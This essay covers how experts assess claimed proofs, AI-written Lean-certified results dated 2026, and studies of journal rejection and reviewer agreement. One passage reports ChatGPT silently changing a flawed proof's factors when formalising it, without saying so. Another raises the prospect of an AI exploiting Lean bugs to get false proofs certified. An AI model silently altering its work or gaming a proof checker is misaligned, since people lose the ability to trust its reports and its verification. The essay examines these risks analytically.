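Critics replied with a different problem, k-XORSAT, whose conditions are equations about zeros and ones, such as "x + y + z is odd". The solutions of random k-XORSAT problems also split into distant clusters as more equations are added. But k-XORSAT is easy, because a computer can eliminate one variable after another, as students do with simultaneous equations. If clustering made k-SAT hard, it would make k-XORSAT hard too. The proof could work only if it relied on a property that k-SAT has and k-XORSAT lacks, and Deolalikar never convincingly identified one.

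The third step is wrong because solutions can be widely scattered and still have a short description, as a simpler example shows. If 1,000 binary variables must each equal the next, the only two solutions are all zeros and all ones. These differ in all 1,000 places, so they are as far apart as possible, yet both are easy to write down.

The critics needed only the outline of the argument and one easy problem that every specialist knows. Neil Immerman, who had helped prove the logical theorem in the second step, then found a more specific gap. Deolalikar's argument covered only a restricted form of the logic, which cannot express every fast algorithm. Within about a week after the manuscript appeared, few specialists still thought the argument could be repaired.

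### What Aaronson's bet conveyed

Scott Aaronson announced within days that if Deolalikar won the $1 million Clay prize for this proof, he would add $200,000. He said he could not afford to lose the money, and he made the offer to show how strongly he doubted the proof. He had not studied the argument, and he praised how the manuscript handled the history of the problem.

Someone who gave the proof a 10% chance of winning the prize would expect to lose $20,000 by making this offer. At 0.1%, the expected loss is $200. The offer therefore meets Spence's condition for a useful signal, since it is much more expensive for someone bluffing about their confidence. It showed that Aaronson's doubts were sincere, but sincere experts can be wrong, and the offer didn't show where the error lay. The k-XORSAT objection was better evidence because other specialists could check it without trusting anyone.

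Aaronson bet against the argument even though he has long thought that its conclusion, P ≠ NP, is almost certainly true. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), he put his confidence at 96%, after lowering it from 97% to 95% earlier in the autumn.

### Known barriers and new ideas

Researchers have also proved that certain kinds of argument cannot settle P versus NP. The oldest of these results, which Gasarch recalls in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), concerns what happens when every algorithm has access to an "oracle", a device that instantly answers one type of question. With some oracles P equals NP, and with others it does not. An argument that works with any oracle therefore cannot settle the question, because its conclusion would be false for some of them. A specialist can start checking a new proof by looking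 for the step that would fail if an oracle were added.

A missing explanation is weaker evidence against a proof than a failed step. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, began reading it that night. Her husband published her first impressions in *Shtetl-Optimized* (Aaronson, 2026). She complained that the paper cited earlier work without an explanation of why it could be used despite known impossibility results. She asked OpenAI's model Astra what the central construction was supposed to achieve, and it assembled an answer from claims all over the paper. She also found the new idea, a strange recursive code unlike the ones specialists normally use.

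The proof had a Lean certificate, so the lack of any discussion of the impossibility results was bad exposition and not a sign of error. A reader who followed Carroll's rule of discarding papers that do not address the obvious objection would have discarded a correct proof of a famous conjecture.

An expert can find the new idea in a paper most easily when earlier researchers have already shown what is missing. In April 2013 the *Annals of Mathematics* received a paper from Yitang Zhang, a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire in his late fifties who had published very little. He had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie less than 70 million apart. The journal accepted the paper 34 days later.

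Specialists already knew what such a proof needed. Primes other than 2 and 5 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, and there is a similar balance among the remainders when primes are divided by other numbers. For primes up to x, a standard theorem guarantees this balance on average for divisors up to about x<sup>1/2</sup>. In 2005 Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım showed that extending this result to any exponent above 1/2 would prove that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes differ by less than some fixed number. Zhang reached 1/2 + 1/584 for divisors with only small prime factors, and showed that this was enough.

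The referees still had to check the new part carefully. But they knew where it was, why others had got stuck there and how Zhang's tools worked, so his lack of a reputation mattered much less.

### Questions that did not settle the matter

Shinichi Mochizuki had a strong reputation, but his readers had no such starting point. In August 2012 he was a number theorist at Kyoto University, and he posted four papers, about 500 pages in total, that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor where a + b = c. Let r be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually r is larger than c. For example, 3 + 4 = 7 gives r = 2 × 3 × 7 = 42. An exception is 1 + 8 = 9, where r is 6. The conjecture is that, for any exponent above 1, c is larger than r raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases.

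Mochizuki built a large theory with its own vocabulary to reach this conclusion, but readers who could not follow the theory could still test its implications. In October 2012, Vesselin Dimitrov and Akshay Venkatesh told him that an inequality in the fourth paper conflicted with known examples. Mochizuki accepted the point, revised the inequality and maintained that the main argument was unaffected.

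In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto and questioned Mochizuki for several days. Their report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, traces the problem to Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. The theory compares several copies of the same mathematical objects. Scholze and Stix argued that if one keeps consistent track of how the copies correspond, the crucial inequality no longer gives any useful information. Mochizuki answered that they had merged copies that must stay separate.

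This check usually works because an author and a critic agree on what would count as an answer. Here, each side took the other's reply as further evidence of a misunderstanding. Mochizuki's own institute published the papers in a journal it runs in 2021, but this persuaded few mathematicians outside his circle. The two sides were still deadlocked in late 2025, when Mochizuki endorsed translating the theory into Lean to settle the matter.

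Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that Scholze had already used Lean to convince himself that one of his theorems was correct, and that a team of volunteers helped to formalize it.

### What a formal proof settles

Once Lean has accepted a formal proof, a reader no longer has to judge the argument by sampling it. The reader only has to read the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof but requires knowledge of the subject to understand.

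The online library *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* gives formal statements of the problems for which the Clay institute offers $1 million each. A claimed solution must prove one of these statements without using "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and without any axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The library marks its statements of the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem as incomplete and not valid targets. Lean could accept a proof of either statement even if the real problem remained unsolved.

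A certificate also does not show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked for a Lean version of this argument, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the result, so the theorem was certified even though the written proof was still wrong.

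Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one place the paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They do not say whether the paper's version is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse that step.

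Lean itself could also contain a mistake. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that bugs in Lean's core once allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could probably exploit such flaws, but he saw no sign of this happening. As of 20 November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been withdrawn.

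### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other. Leslie Valiant conjectured this in 1979 as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, both are sums of products of entries, one from each row and column, and they differ only in their plus and minus signs.

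Computers calculate large determinants quickly. The new proofs show that no comparably fast method exists for the permanent using only addition and multiplication. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that an n × n permanent needs at least about 2<sup>c(log n)<sup>4/3</sup></sup> operations, for some constant c. Any fixed power of n equals 2<sup>k log n</sup> for some constant k, which is smaller than this bound once n is large enough.

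Anthropic published a 70-page paper with about 73,000 lines of Lean code. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that, according to the repository, no human mathematician had yet checked the proof. Fortnow and Aaronson still accepted the result within a day, and spent their time on questions the Lean proof could not settle.

Fortnow looked for the new idea. He found that the argument splits into two cases, one of which uses diagonalization, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. He also explained why the result does not settle P versus NP. Algebraic circuits may be much weaker than the logical circuits in ordinary computers. Testing an algebraic circuit on random numbers quickly shows whether it computes anything other than zero, but the corresponding question for logical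 circuits is as hard as any problem in NP.

Aaronson asked how the proofs got past the "natural proofs" barrier, a result that rules out, under standard assumptions in cryptography, many arguments based on an easily recognised property that most functions share. He thought diagonalization got them past it, because it targets a specific function. Tom Gur of Cambridge said the work went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before, and Varun Kanade of Oxford said that P versus NP would still need new methods. Both comments come from *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese news report that drew on New Scientist.

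The specialists were interpreting the same certified theorem, but they disagreed about what would come next. Fortnow wrote that P versus NP remained "far out of reach for man or machine", and in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) he told new readers not to hold their breath. Aaronson now felt for the first time that a proof was "not far".

### The exponent 9/4

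Aaronson wrote that in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), after OpenAI released another result the next day. The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, measures how quickly the work grows when computers multiply larger tables of numbers. Doubling the width of the tables multiplies the work by about 2<sup>ω</sup>. The school method has an exponent of 3, so the work grows eightfold. Many specialists expected the best possible value to be 2, which would mean fourfold growth. OpenAI proved that the best possible value is exactly 9/4, which means nearly fivefold growth.

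Prior expectations would have badly misled a reader in this case. Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that ω = 2. He doubted them, but he never expected that proving any value above 2 would be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Gasarch had considered 2.25 "pretty enough that it could be optimal", but as he admits in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. If a stranger had sent either of them this result as a 111-page paper without Lean code, they would have had good reasons to leave it unread.

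In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) read the formal statement instead of the proof. The short statement defines which programs qualify, counts each operation as one unit, requires the exact product, and gives the exponent as 9/4. He noticed one difference: the paper's main theorem allows division, but the formal statement does not. Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions does not change the exponent over infinite number systems, so this difference hardly affects the main result. But the certificate does not cover the paper's more precise claim that at least n<sup>9/4</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions are necessary. A specialist can find and assess such a difference in far less time than it takes to read 111 pages.

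Other mathematicians had already reworked the first half of the result, the October proof that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable. Rafael Pass found an independent proof, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the result to every number system. Amir Shpilka explained it for other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (2026). Complexity theorists did similar work after OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slow any algorithm for 3SAT must be. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow said he had not verified the proof but called the hypothesis "toast" and referred readers to a simpler version by Ryan O'Donnell. These specialists judged from the certificate that the work was worth their time.

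Aaronson now assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise. His evidence supports making that assumption only for proofs with Lean certificates, because the retractions he mentions all involved results without them.

### What it leaves to judgement

Lean checks whether a theorem follows, but not whether someone proved it earlier or whether anyone should care, and AI-written papers often leave out the earlier work they build on. Terence Tao, quoted by a participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), pointed out that a machine-generated proof can pass every test and still lack the insight people normally gain while finding a proof. Grant Sanderson argues in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that mathematicians used new proofs as a proxy for understanding and should now give similar credit for explanations that show where an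 idea comes from. A reader who wants to learn something from a paper therefore still has to triage certified proofs.

A certificate can also make an unproved claim look proved. On 30 August 2026 the company AIX Global Innovations uploaded a 54-page paper claiming to solve all six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. *AIX Global Innovations Claims to Have Solved All Six Millennium Prize Problems*, an analysis on the website PostQuantum.com, pointed out that the company's own Lean audit contradicted the claim. Lean had checked only that the conclusions followed from certain premises, and AIX had not proved the premises.

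Anyone can do this in one line:

`theorem rh (h : RiemannHypothesis) : RiemannHypothesis := h`

Lean accepts a theorem that assumes the Riemann Hypothesis and then concludes it, because the theorem states only that if the hypothesis is true, then it is true. The proof contains no "sorry", and the unproved premise doesn't appear in Lean's list of axioms because it is part of the theorem's statement. In a real file, an author could hide the premise inside a long definition with a harmless name, so a reader has to check whether everything the theorem assumes has been proved.

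Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November did not fix AIX's argument. An expert can tell the two proofs apart without following either one, because the formal statement Claude proved assumes nothing that still needs proof.

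## How often is important or novel work turned away?

Editors rarely learn which of their rejections were mistakes, but a few scientists they turned away later won Nobel Prizes and wrote about the rejection. In *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*, Campanario (2009) examined autobiographies, Nobel lectures and interviews of laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine. He found 24 laureates whose work had met resistance from journal editors or referees, and 19 who recalled that other scientists had doubted or ignored their discoveries.

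### Rejected papers that won prizes

The journals gave quite different reasons.

| Reason | Examples from Campanario |
|---|---|
| No room | In 1937 *Nature* had enough letters to fill its columns for seven or eight weeks, so it declined Hans Krebs's first report of the citric acid cycle, by which cells get energy from food |
| Wrong journal | A biochemical journal found Arne Tiselius's method for separating proteins too "physical" |
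| Not new or interesting enough | The *Journal of Chemical Physics* twice rejected Richard Ernst's improvement to magnetic resonance; a referee found the scanning tunnelling microscope "not interesting enough" |
| Contradicts accepted knowledge | A referee insisted that helium-3 could not do what the discoverers of its superfluidity suggested |
| Errors or too little evidence | A referee found mistakes in Robert Laughlin's first theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect; a journal wanted more experiments from Macfarlane Burnet on antibodies |

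Only the helium-3 case fits the popular story of experts defending an orthodoxy. Campanario thinks most of his cases show real resistance to discovery, but he accepts that some rejections were justified, including Laughlin's. Other rejections did science little harm. Krebs, for example, sent his paper to another journal, *Enzymologia*, which published it within two months.

Economists tell similar stories. For *How Are the Mighty Fallen*, Gans and Shepherd (1994) asked leading economists about their rejections and received more than 60 essays, 15 of them from Nobel winners. Most had had papers rejected, in many cases frequently. According to the survey's opening, which Michael Nielsen quotes in a blog post of the same name, the question went to over 140 economists and more than 60% replied.

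The best-known case in economics is George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'", for which he shared the 2001 Nobel prize with Spence and Joseph Stiglitz. Akerlof argued that buyers of used cars know less than sellers about the cars' faults, so they offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the average gets worse until the market may collapse. In *Writing "The Market for 'Lemons'"*, Akerlof (2003) recalls that two journals rejected the paper because they did not publish on such trivial subjects. A third sent two careful referee reports arguing that the paper was wrong, because farmers grade and sell eggs without difficulty and because economics would be different if the paper was correct. The fourth journal accepted it.

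### What the lists leave out

These stories show that false rejections happen, but not how often. We would need to know how many important papers editors received to calculate what share of them they rejected, and the total number of rejections to calculate how often a rejection is a mistake. Campanario's list contains neither number because it starts from people who succeeded.

By 2009 more than 500 people had won a Nobel Prize in the sciences, so his 24 make up roughly 5% of them. That figure is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because he could include only laureates who had described a rejection. He left out Hartmut Michel, for example, because he found no account by Michel himself, even though *Nature* had admitted rejecting the paper.

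The lists also omit authors who gave up. If a journal rejected an important paper and the author never published it, nobody would know to ask about it. The lists also leave out the bad papers that editors were right to refuse, so an editor who rejected one landmark paper and 10,000 worthless ones would look just as foolish as an editor who rejected one landmark paper and ten worthless ones.

### What happened to 1,008 medical papers

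In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (2015), Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted about ten years earlier to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*. Editors rejected more than 700 of them without sending them out for peer review. Other journals later published 757 of the rejected papers, and the remaining 189 disappeared or changed beyond recognition.

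The three journals' screening worked on average. The 62 accepted papers were cited more than the rejected ones, and papers rejected after outside review were cited more than those rejected before it. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them before outside review.

Both findings can be true because far more papers were rejected than accepted. Suppose 4% of accepted papers and 2% of rejected ones become major successes. The 62 accepted papers would then include two or three successes, and the 757 rejected ones about 15.

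Missing all 14 is also less damning when compared with chance. If the journals had drawn their 62 papers at random, they would have picked one of the top 14 on average, and none about a third of the time. So the result shows that editors were not very good at spotting future successes, but not that they were hostile to them. If accepted papers had been five times as likely as rejected ones to reach the top 14, the chance of missing every one would have been under 1%.

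The desk rejections fit this reading. Editors desk-rejected 86% of the top 14 and between 70% and 80% of all the manuscripts, a small difference for so few papers. These figures can't show whether the journals were scared of unconventional research, as Siler wondered, because a paper can attract many citations without being unconventional.

Editors still make most of these decisions without reviewers. Between 2015 and 2020, editors rejected roughly 80% of submissions to *Science* and more than 70% of those to *Science Advances* before review, according to a 2026 study of more than 110,000 submissions to the two journals, summarised in CORDIS's *The truth about getting published in science*. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* (2026) describes a typical desk rejection as one editor's quick decision, often based on the title, the abstract and a skim of the rest. The editor judges novelty,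 fit and likely interest, none of which has an objective definition. Editors of the same journal agree only modestly when they screen the same papers.

### Other journals, and the problem of space

Bornmann and Daniel (2010), in *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication*, studied *Angewandte Chemie*, a leading chemistry journal that is much less selective. Their earlier research found that about 70% of its decisions agreed with later citations. In another 15%, the editors accepted a paper that was cited no more than the average rejected one. In the last 15%, they rejected a paper that was cited at least as often as the average accepted one. The journal rejected about half of the manuscripts it reviewed, so by this standard more than a quarter of its rejections were mistakes.

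Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues followed a year of submissions to the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* in *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* (2011). They scored citations so that 1 was the average for the whole group. Papers the journal published averaged 1.6, and rejected papers published elsewhere averaged 1.1.

| Where authors submitted | Manuscripts | Accepted | Rejected papers later published elsewhere |
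|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading medical journals | 1,008 | 62 (6%) | 757 of 946 (80%) |
| *Angewandte Chemie* | 1,899 | 878 (46%) | 959 of 1,021 (94%) |
| *Journal of General Internal Medicine* | 507 | 128 (25%) | 243 of 331 (73%) |

Most rejected papers are eventually published, but researchers could not find a published version of between 6% and 27% of them. We cannot tell from these studies whether any of those missing papers were important.

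Even with perfect judgement, journals would reject good papers because they have limited space. Bornmann and Daniel illustrate this with an imaginary journal that accepts 30 of every 100 submissions, although 80 deserve publication. Its reviewers' ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with how good the papers turn out to be, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Of the accepted papers, 94% (about 28) are good, but the journal rejects the other 52 good papers. Perfect judgement would rescue only two of these, and the other 50 could be published only if the journal had more space or another journal accepted them.

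Stricter review may also raise the average quality of a journal's papers while excluding some of the best. The Scientist's *PNAS review policy by numbers* reports a comparison of more than 2,600 papers in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* from 2004 and 2005. Papers that went through standard review were cited more on average than those by academy members, who could use a special route into the journal. But among the most cited tenth of each group, the members' papers were cited more. This is weak evidence against strict review, because academy members are eminent scientists whose best papers might have attracted more attention by any route.

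### Are the most cited papers the most important?

In a blog post responding to Siler's study, the BMJ (2014) asked what evidence there was that journal selection was failing. Its editor, Fiona Godlee, said elsewhere that the decisions were largely about relevance to readers, and that an excellent biotechnology paper might fall outside a clinical journal's subject. An editor who rejects such a paper has not necessarily misjudged it, even if it later becomes famous.

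Citations show how much other researchers use or discuss a paper. The most cited papers in science tend to describe widely used methods rather than revolutionary ideas. Among the key papers behind Nobel Prizes, the median paper had fewer citations than 435 others from around the same time. Citations also do not establish that a paper is correct. Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent 1998 paper in *The Lancet*, which suggested a link between a childhood vaccine and autism, has more than a thousand citations, many from critics.

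The period over which citations are counted also matters. Allan Cormack published the mathematics behind the CT scanner in a well-known physics journal in 1963 and 1964. Campanario notes that the two papers had received only seven citations by 1973, and Cormack won a Nobel Prize for them in 1979. Bornmann and Daniel, like Jackson and colleagues, counted citations over about three years. By that measure, rejecting Cormack's papers would have looked like the right decision.

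### Does rejection improve a paper?

A false rejection does less harm if the author comes back with something better. After his rejection, Burnet gathered more data and set out his theory in a monograph, whose second edition contained his prize-winning discovery. John Polanyi, the son of Michael Polanyi, proposed a new kind of laser in a paper that *Physical Review Letters* rejected as lacking scientific interest. Another journal published the identical text in 1961, so the rejection had not improved it.

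Results from larger studies conflict. Vincent Calcagno and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2012 that papers previously rejected elsewhere collected slightly more citations than other papers in the same journal, and suggested that review and revision might have improved the rejected papers. But *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (2018) found that papers known to have been rejected earlier collected only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that accepted them. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* studied papers that a computer simulation journal had rejected. Of those that reached other journals, 57% went to journals with a higher impact factor, which measures how often a journal's recent articles are cited. Only 38% of those papers outperformed the articles in the journal that had rejected them.

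None of these comparisons shows what would have happened to the same paper without a rejection. A weak paper may improve a lot with revision and still do worse than a strong one that no journal rejected.

Reviewers of accepted papers concentrate on matters that could improve the science. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, used a large language model to analyse reviewers' reports and authors' replies for *Nature Communications* papers from 2017 to 2024. Reviewers were most demanding in the first round and focused more on the central claims than on presentation. Papers that faced tougher review went on to have more impact. Criticism may have improved them, or reviewers may demand more of papers that make important claims. The data cover only published papers, so they exclude authors whose work did not get through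 tough review.

### Do reviewers mark down novel proposals?

A journal can miss a landmark paper without being biased against new ideas, so researchers have tried to measure novelty directly. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, did this in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition attracted 150 proposals on endocrine disease, averaging about six pages each. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished scientists and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, which produced 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. The evaluators worked alone and did not know who had written the proposals.

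A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical subject terms. Boudreau and colleagues then calculated what share of the proposal's term pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. A proposal with 12 terms has 66 pairs, so if 11 of those pairs were new, a sixth of its pairs would be novel.

A little novelty raised proposals' scores, and the penalty for novelty came mostly from the most novel fifth. The simplest model fits a straight line, so it does not capture this pattern. It estimates that the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel one.

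Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, with the nearest scoring roughly one point below the furthest. The researchers assigned proposals at random, so this difference very likely comes from the evaluators, not the proposals. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more flaws. They found no sign that specialists were protecting their territory by being especially hard on novel proposals near their own work.

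The novelty result is less secure, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal. The researchers adjusted for each proposal's subject, length and references, and for its author's record, which limited this analysis to 689 scores. They could not rule out that highly novel proposals are worse on average, in which case the low scores would be accurate.

Mistakenly rejecting a grant proposal can do more damage than mistakenly rejecting a journal paper. Boudreau and colleagues cite research suggesting that scientists abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the research described in them.

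### Novel papers after publication

*Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) measured the novelty of every research article from 2001 in the Web of Science, a citation database covering all fields. It counted an article as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs that were harder to combine. For example, an article might be the first to cite both a metallurgy journal and a child psychology journal.

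Highly novel papers were more likely than ordinary papers to end up among the most cited, but less likely to be among them over a short period. In a summary for the LSE Impact Blog (2016), the researchers explained that moderately novel papers needed at least nine years to gain a clear advantage. Studies that count three years of citations will therefore tend to underestimate how many novel papers journals wrongly reject.

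Highly novel papers also appeared in journals whose impact factors were 18% lower than those of journals that published comparable papers. The researchers took this as a sign that novel papers had more difficulty getting into leading journals. But they studied only published papers, so they could not tell whether leading journals had rejected the novel ones or never received them. *Higher novelty longer handling process* (Information Matters, 2022) describes a later study of 700,000 publications, which found that journals took longer to handle more novel papers.

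### Forty-nine journals that preferred novelty

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, had what Wang and colleagues lacked, records of rejections. They analysed about 27,000 submissions to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals. They also used pairs of cited journals, but a pair did not have to be entirely new. For each pair they calculated

z = (times papers cited the pair together − times expected by chance) / standard deviation of the chance result.

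A low z means the pair is unusual. A paper's novelty score depended on its most unusual pairs and its conventionality score on its typical pair, so a paper could score highly on both.

Journals accepted the most novel fifth of papers 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. The average acceptance rate was 32%. The preference came mainly from editors. At *Cell*, editors were 14.5 points more likely to send the most novel papers out for review, and among papers with equally positive reviews, they still favoured the most novel by 18.1 points. Outside reviewers showed no strong preference for or against novelty.

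But conventionality mattered more. The most conventional fifth of papers had a 19.9-point advantage over the least conventional fifth, although *Cell* was again an exception, with less conventional papers doing better there. Papers that cited an unusually wide range of journals did slightly worse. The safest submissions combined a few surprising connections with a mostly familiar body of work.

The study left out many rejected papers, including about half of those rejected by *Cell*, because the researchers calculated novelty from the reference list of the published version and could not find these papers in print. This gap can distort the acceptance rates. Suppose a journal receives 100 novel and 100 ordinary papers and accepts ten of each. Other journals later publish 40 of the rejected novel papers and 60 of the rejected ordinary ones. The researchers would then calculate an acceptance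 rate of 20% (10 / 50) for novel papers and 14% (10 / 70) for ordinary ones, even though the journal accepted both at the same rate.

Teplitskiy and colleagues think a severe bias of this kind is unlikely. The submitted and published versions of 2,778 *Cell* papers had similar novelty scores. But all of those papers were published, so the comparison cannot show what the missing ones were like.

Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, examined more than 28,000 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that factors besides novelty significantly affected which papers got in.

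### Can these results be reconciled?

| Study | What counts as novel | How novel work fared |
|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Medical terms that had never appeared together | The most novel proposals received lower scores |
| Wang and colleagues | Journals that no paper had cited together | Lower-impact journals and slow recognition, then more top-cited papers |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Journals that papers rarely cite together | Journals accepted it more often |

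All three measures detect unusual combinations, but none detects whether a paper contradicts what its readers believe. Thomas Cech's discovery that RNA can act as an enzyme outraged some specialists, but he could have reported it while citing only ordinary biochemistry journals. Conversely, a paper that applies a standard statistical method to an unexpected subject could score as highly novel without upsetting anyone. So the 5.9-point advantage is not good evidence that journals welcome papers that contradict their readers' beliefs.

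The timing of the judgement probably explains part of the disagreement. Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a model by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom, in which unbiased evaluators who like surprising ideas still reject them as proposals but accept them as papers. An idea can surprise evaluators only if they doubted it beforehand, and a proposal gives them little reason to change their minds because it lacks the results a finished paper has.

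The odds rule for cues also applies here. Suppose evaluators give a surprising idea a 5% chance of being right, or odds of 1:19. A funding panel that sees only the idea has to decide based on that 5% chance. If an experiment then produces evidence that is 20 times as likely when the idea is right as when it is wrong, the odds become 20:19, and a journal editor can decide based on a chance of just over 50%.

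In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health to fund an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. The reviewers refused because they thought the new DNA had almost no chance of finding its matching sequence. By 1984 he had good evidence that it could, and he applied again. The same panel reversed its decision in a reply that began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice."

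## How reliable is a full expert review?

People usually test a quick screen by comparing it with the full review that would have followed. They count it as a mistake to set aside a paper that the reviewers would have accepted. This assumes that a second group of reviewers would agree with the first, but researchers have often found that such groups disagree.

### Measuring agreement

Two reviewers who reject most papers will often agree by accident. Suppose they read the same 100 papers, each recommends 20, and eight papers appear on both lists. They agree about those eight and about the 68 that neither recommends, or 76% of the total. Choosing at random, they would have agreed about 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement:

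kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

For numerical scores, researchers more often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers. Suppose three papers receive scores of 3 and 5, 5 and 7, and 7 and 9, each from a different pair of reviewers. The averages are 4, 6 and 8, with a variance of 4. The variance within each pair is 2. Averaging two scores halves that to 1, so differences between reviewers account for 1 of the 4 and differences between papers for the other 3. The ICC is 3 / (3 + 2), or 0.6.

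Now suppose the papers are more alike and receive 5 and 7, 6 and 8, and 7 and 9. Each pair still differs by two points, but the averages have a variance of only 1, which the reviewers' differences alone would produce, so the ICC is zero. A low ICC can therefore mean that the reviewers disagree a lot or that the papers hardly differ.

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean ICC for a single reviewer was 0.34, and the mean kappa was 0.17. Small studies tended to report more agreement than large ones, perhaps because journals seldom publish small studies that find little agreement, so even these low figures may be too high. A calculation that gave large studies more weight put the ICC at 0.23. Agreement did not differ detectably between fields, or between journals that hid authors'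 names and those that did not.

Averaging several reviewers helps. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r at 0.34, the average rating of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.61, and it takes six reviewers to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) found lower reliability among grant reviewers. In almost 135,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders, the ICC for a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, but they averaged fewer than 5. Correcting for strict and lenient reviewers would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%.

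### Twenty-five grant applications

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, reproduced the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to examine how 43 reviewers judged the same 25 applications. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, explains that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

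Real NIH panels also meet to discuss applications. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured how discussion affected agreement in four mock panels, using a statistic that, like kappa, is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.08 among individual reviewers before they met. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them. Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer together, but their agreement was no sign that another panel would reach the same verdict.

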